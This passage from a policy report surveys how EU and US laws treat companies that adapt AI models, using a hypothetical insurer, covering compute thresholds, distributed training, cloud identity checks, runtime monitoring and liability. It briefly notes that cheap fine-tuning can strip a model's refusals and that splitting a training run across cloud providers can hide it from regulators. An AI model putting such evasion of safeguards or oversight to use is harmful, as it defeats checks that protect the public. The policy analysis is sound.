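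Calder would then be both provider and deployer of a high-risk system, even if it had downloaded the model and trained nothing. It would have to manage the risks, check the quality of any data it trained on, keep logs and make sure a competent person could overrule the system. However, an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no change to the compute thresholds.

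Some deployers, including insurers that price life and health cover, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This duty too begins in December 2027, and the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment. Since August 2026, the law has also required that people talking to a chatbot be told it is a machine.

Data-protection law applies separately, whatever the size of the model. Calder needs a lawful basis for training on its customers' files, and a stronger one for their medical letters. It has to tell people how it uses their data and respond to requests for access or erasure. With some exceptions, it may not let a machine alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. Having a handler approve every draft without reading it might not satisfy that rule.

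Calder would owe most of this even if it rented a model, but the provider's contract would then cover part of the work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias. This could help Calder test whether its offers depend on how well people write. Broader changes to data-protection law were still being negotiated at that point.

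### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much higher thresholds than the EU's. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Annual revenue at which the fullest duties begin | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
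| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both laws require the largest developers to publish and follow procedures for managing catastrophic risks, but neither requires a licence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the Californian bill, which lost safety and liability provisions before it became law.

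A company that modifies a model is almost certain to fall outside these laws. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the total, but a company is a frontier developer only if it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP itself. Thomson Reuters has more than enough revenue to qualify, but its continued pre-training took at most 1/400 of that compute. Cursor's model with SpaceX, however, could pass the threshold in about a month if the 100,000 chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed.

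When Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) appeared on 1 September, no federal law overrode the state laws. Congress had not passed a comprehensive framework, and the White House had earlier revoked a federal reporting rule that also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois has passed a similar law to California's and New York's, with independent audits. All three states can let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, but in California and New York this covers only incident reports.

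More states were regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the next Congress may want different terms.

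### Capability gains without a large training run

Legislators like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Compute also closely tracks the cost of training. If H100 chips cost $2 an hour and run at 40% of their maximum speed, 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000, 10²⁵ costs $14 million and 10²⁶ costs $140 million. A start-up with a modest budget can therefore be sure that the heaviest duties don't apply to it.

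But compute is a poor measure of a modification's danger. Training on 10,000 harmless instructions can leave Llama 3.1 8B answering most harmful requests. If each example held 500 tokens, one pass would use about a millionth of the compute needed to make the modifier a provider. The Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, could in principle cover removing safeguards from a very capable model, but the one-third compute threshold, its practical indicator, never would.

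Models can also become more capable after training ends. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe three kinds of "non-model gains", which do not come from improving the base model:

- A model can do more computing for each answer, for example by writing several attempts and combining them. One such method brought a Qwen model of four billion weights level with o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI model.
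- Someone can build a better system around the model, with tools, carefully designed prompts or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown security flaw.
- An organisation can combine the model with something its developer never had, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

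The examples given of special assets are mostly governmental, but the definition also fits a company's private archive, such as Thomson Reuters' legal databases. No law measures what those databases add to a model.

Existing thresholds do not account for the first kind of gain. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP samples many answers and matches a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that answers once. The smaller model would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below California's.

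An obvious objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since most of the impressive systems run on the best models or close to them. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but reply that as cheaply available abilities improve, more people can do something dangerous even if the best systems are no better. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would probably benefit if regulators paid more attention to the companies that build on models. That doesn't make the argument wrong, though, and GLM-5.3's rapid gains in hacking without a new base model support it.

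### Training on scattered computers

A regulator who wants to find large training runs can look for large data centres. This worked while training needed thousands of chips in one building, connected by very fast cables. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* why that requirement is changing.

In the usual method, many copies of a model train at once on different parts of the data and combine their adjustments after each step. If the model has 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, every copy must send 20 gigabytes per step. That takes nearly three minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection, which is far too slow if a step lasts a few seconds. Newer algorithms let each copy train alone for many steps before combining, and often cut communication about 500-fold. The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model of about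 10 billion weights, on chips in several continents. The chips combined their work once every 38 minutes.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these algorithms. In distributed training, one company coordinates several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms contribute computers and no central body coordinates them. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote, and models trained this way did worse than others of the same size.

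One company could use the technique to hide a training run by splitting it among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The company's legal duties would stay the same, because the EU and California count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. But a false declaration would be harder to detect unless the cloud providers compared records.

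When several organisations build a model together, the Commission's guidelines usually treat their coordinator as the provider. A decentralised network without a coordinator might leave nobody to fine, and nobody who could switch the model off. But decentralised training could let ten insurers build a fraud model together without sharing their claims files, although the finished model might still repeat what was in them. It could also give people an alternative to a few large developers. For now, Kryś and colleagues expect those developers to stay ahead, since they can adopt the same algorithms and own far more chips.

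### Identity checks by cloud providers

Banks have to know who their customers are, and several researchers want the same rule for companies that rent out AI chips. A cloud provider would have to verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a certain number of chips, keep records and refuse known criminals. Calder could comply in an afternoon by sending its insurance licence.

The size at which checks begin matters a great deal. The 3.6 × 10²² FLOP run in the earlier example would take about 25,000 H100-hours, or 64 chips for a little over two weeks. Plenty of scientific work needs that much computing. Stripping the refusals from an existing model takes so little that checks would cover it only if they applied to almost every customer.

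Critics also object that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with privacy rules, according to Goemans and colleagues, who add that it is uncertain whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially viable. An identity check also doesn't show what the customer is training. The cloud provider would have to inspect the work to find out, and preventing such inspection is one of the main reasons companies train their own models. A criminal can rent through a front company, and anyone with their own chips avoids the check. Kryś and colleagues judged that work on such schemes was progressing too slowly to keep up with distributed training.

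### Controls when a model runs

Governments could instead regulate how models are run. A cloud provider might examine the logs only when a sudden rise in computing coincides with an automated warning about dangerous content. Goemans and colleagues think such signals are more useful together than alone.

Checking individual requests would cover models of any size and would include gains that need no training. But Ansari points out that it intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking training runs does, and that the law for it is less developed than the technology. The checks would also have to handle huge numbers of small, automatic requests, and they would add little for a modified model running on its owner's machines.

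### Liability and insurance

Liability applies whether or not a regulator has noticed a model. If Calder underpays a claimant, she can sue Calder under her policy without knowing whether a model or a human handler got the figure wrong. Calder would struggle to recover the money from Alibaba, because licences for open weights usually exclude liability. A customer of a large laboratory may have a contract that covers certain claims, such as copyright claims. A company that owns its model is less dependent on a laboratory but gives up much of that protection.

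The EU is about to extend liability for defective products to software, under a new Product Liability Directive that covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer, however much compute it used. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover a low settlement offer, so the claimant would still rely on her policy for that.

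Lawsuits are less useful when the harm is much larger than the company's assets. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $100,000 precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save the public an average of $5 million but save the firm only $25,000, because the firm cannot lose more than it has. A firm that cared only about money would not pay for the precaution. Liability can also be hard to prove, since the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

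Compulsory insurance could correct part of this. An insurer that had to pay for the damage would want evidence of testing before it sold cover, and would charge careless firms more. But it would have few past claims from which to estimate the risk, and the losses might not be independent, as when an insurer covers a whole town against flooding. If a thousand firms each had a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, and the losses were unrelated, the insurer would pay about $10 million in most years. If all thousand had built on one base model with the same hidden flaw, it might pay nothing for decades and then $1 billion at once.

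### Small developers and the cost of compliance

People who worry that small developers escape scrutiny have good evidence. Under the one-third line, almost nobody who adapts a model becomes its provider, and the American thresholds exclude even Thomson Reuters. Companies can also start from open-weight models only months behind the best, so a small firm can have a very capable model without any of the duties its original developer would have had to meet.

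The opposite worry is that rules strict enough to include these firms would leave training to the largest companies. Suppose a legal file on a model, with the tests to support it, costs $300,000. That would add less than 1% to the $40 million that Thomson Reuters spent, but 50% to Calder's imagined $600,000 project. Goemans and colleagues accept that licensing organisations may favour established firms, and that internal safety rules can turn into box-ticking. The July amendments to the AI Act offer smaller firms simpler paperwork and lower penalties, though White & Case notes that many substantive requirements remain.

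Supervisors also have limited time. If the AI Office's 36 evaluators had to examine the more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, each would have nearly 2,800 to review. A rule covering all those models would go mostly unenforced, and honest companies would bear most of the burden. Ansari cites researchers who would therefore begin with voluntary guidance for companies that adapt models and keep binding duties for the developers whose models they adapt.

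For a company like Calder, rules based on use are probably the better fit. An unfair offer harms a claimant equally whether the insurer trained, rented or downloaded the model, so the same duties can apply in each case. The duties also depend on what the company uses the model for, so Calder would have few for summarising its own policy wordings and many more for ranking job applicants.

Rules on use do little about someone who strips a strong model's safeguards and publishes the result anonymously. That person has no customers and perhaps no known address, and used too little computing to trigger any threshold or practical identity check. That leaves the law to act on the developer that decides whether to publish the weights and the site that hosts the altered copy.
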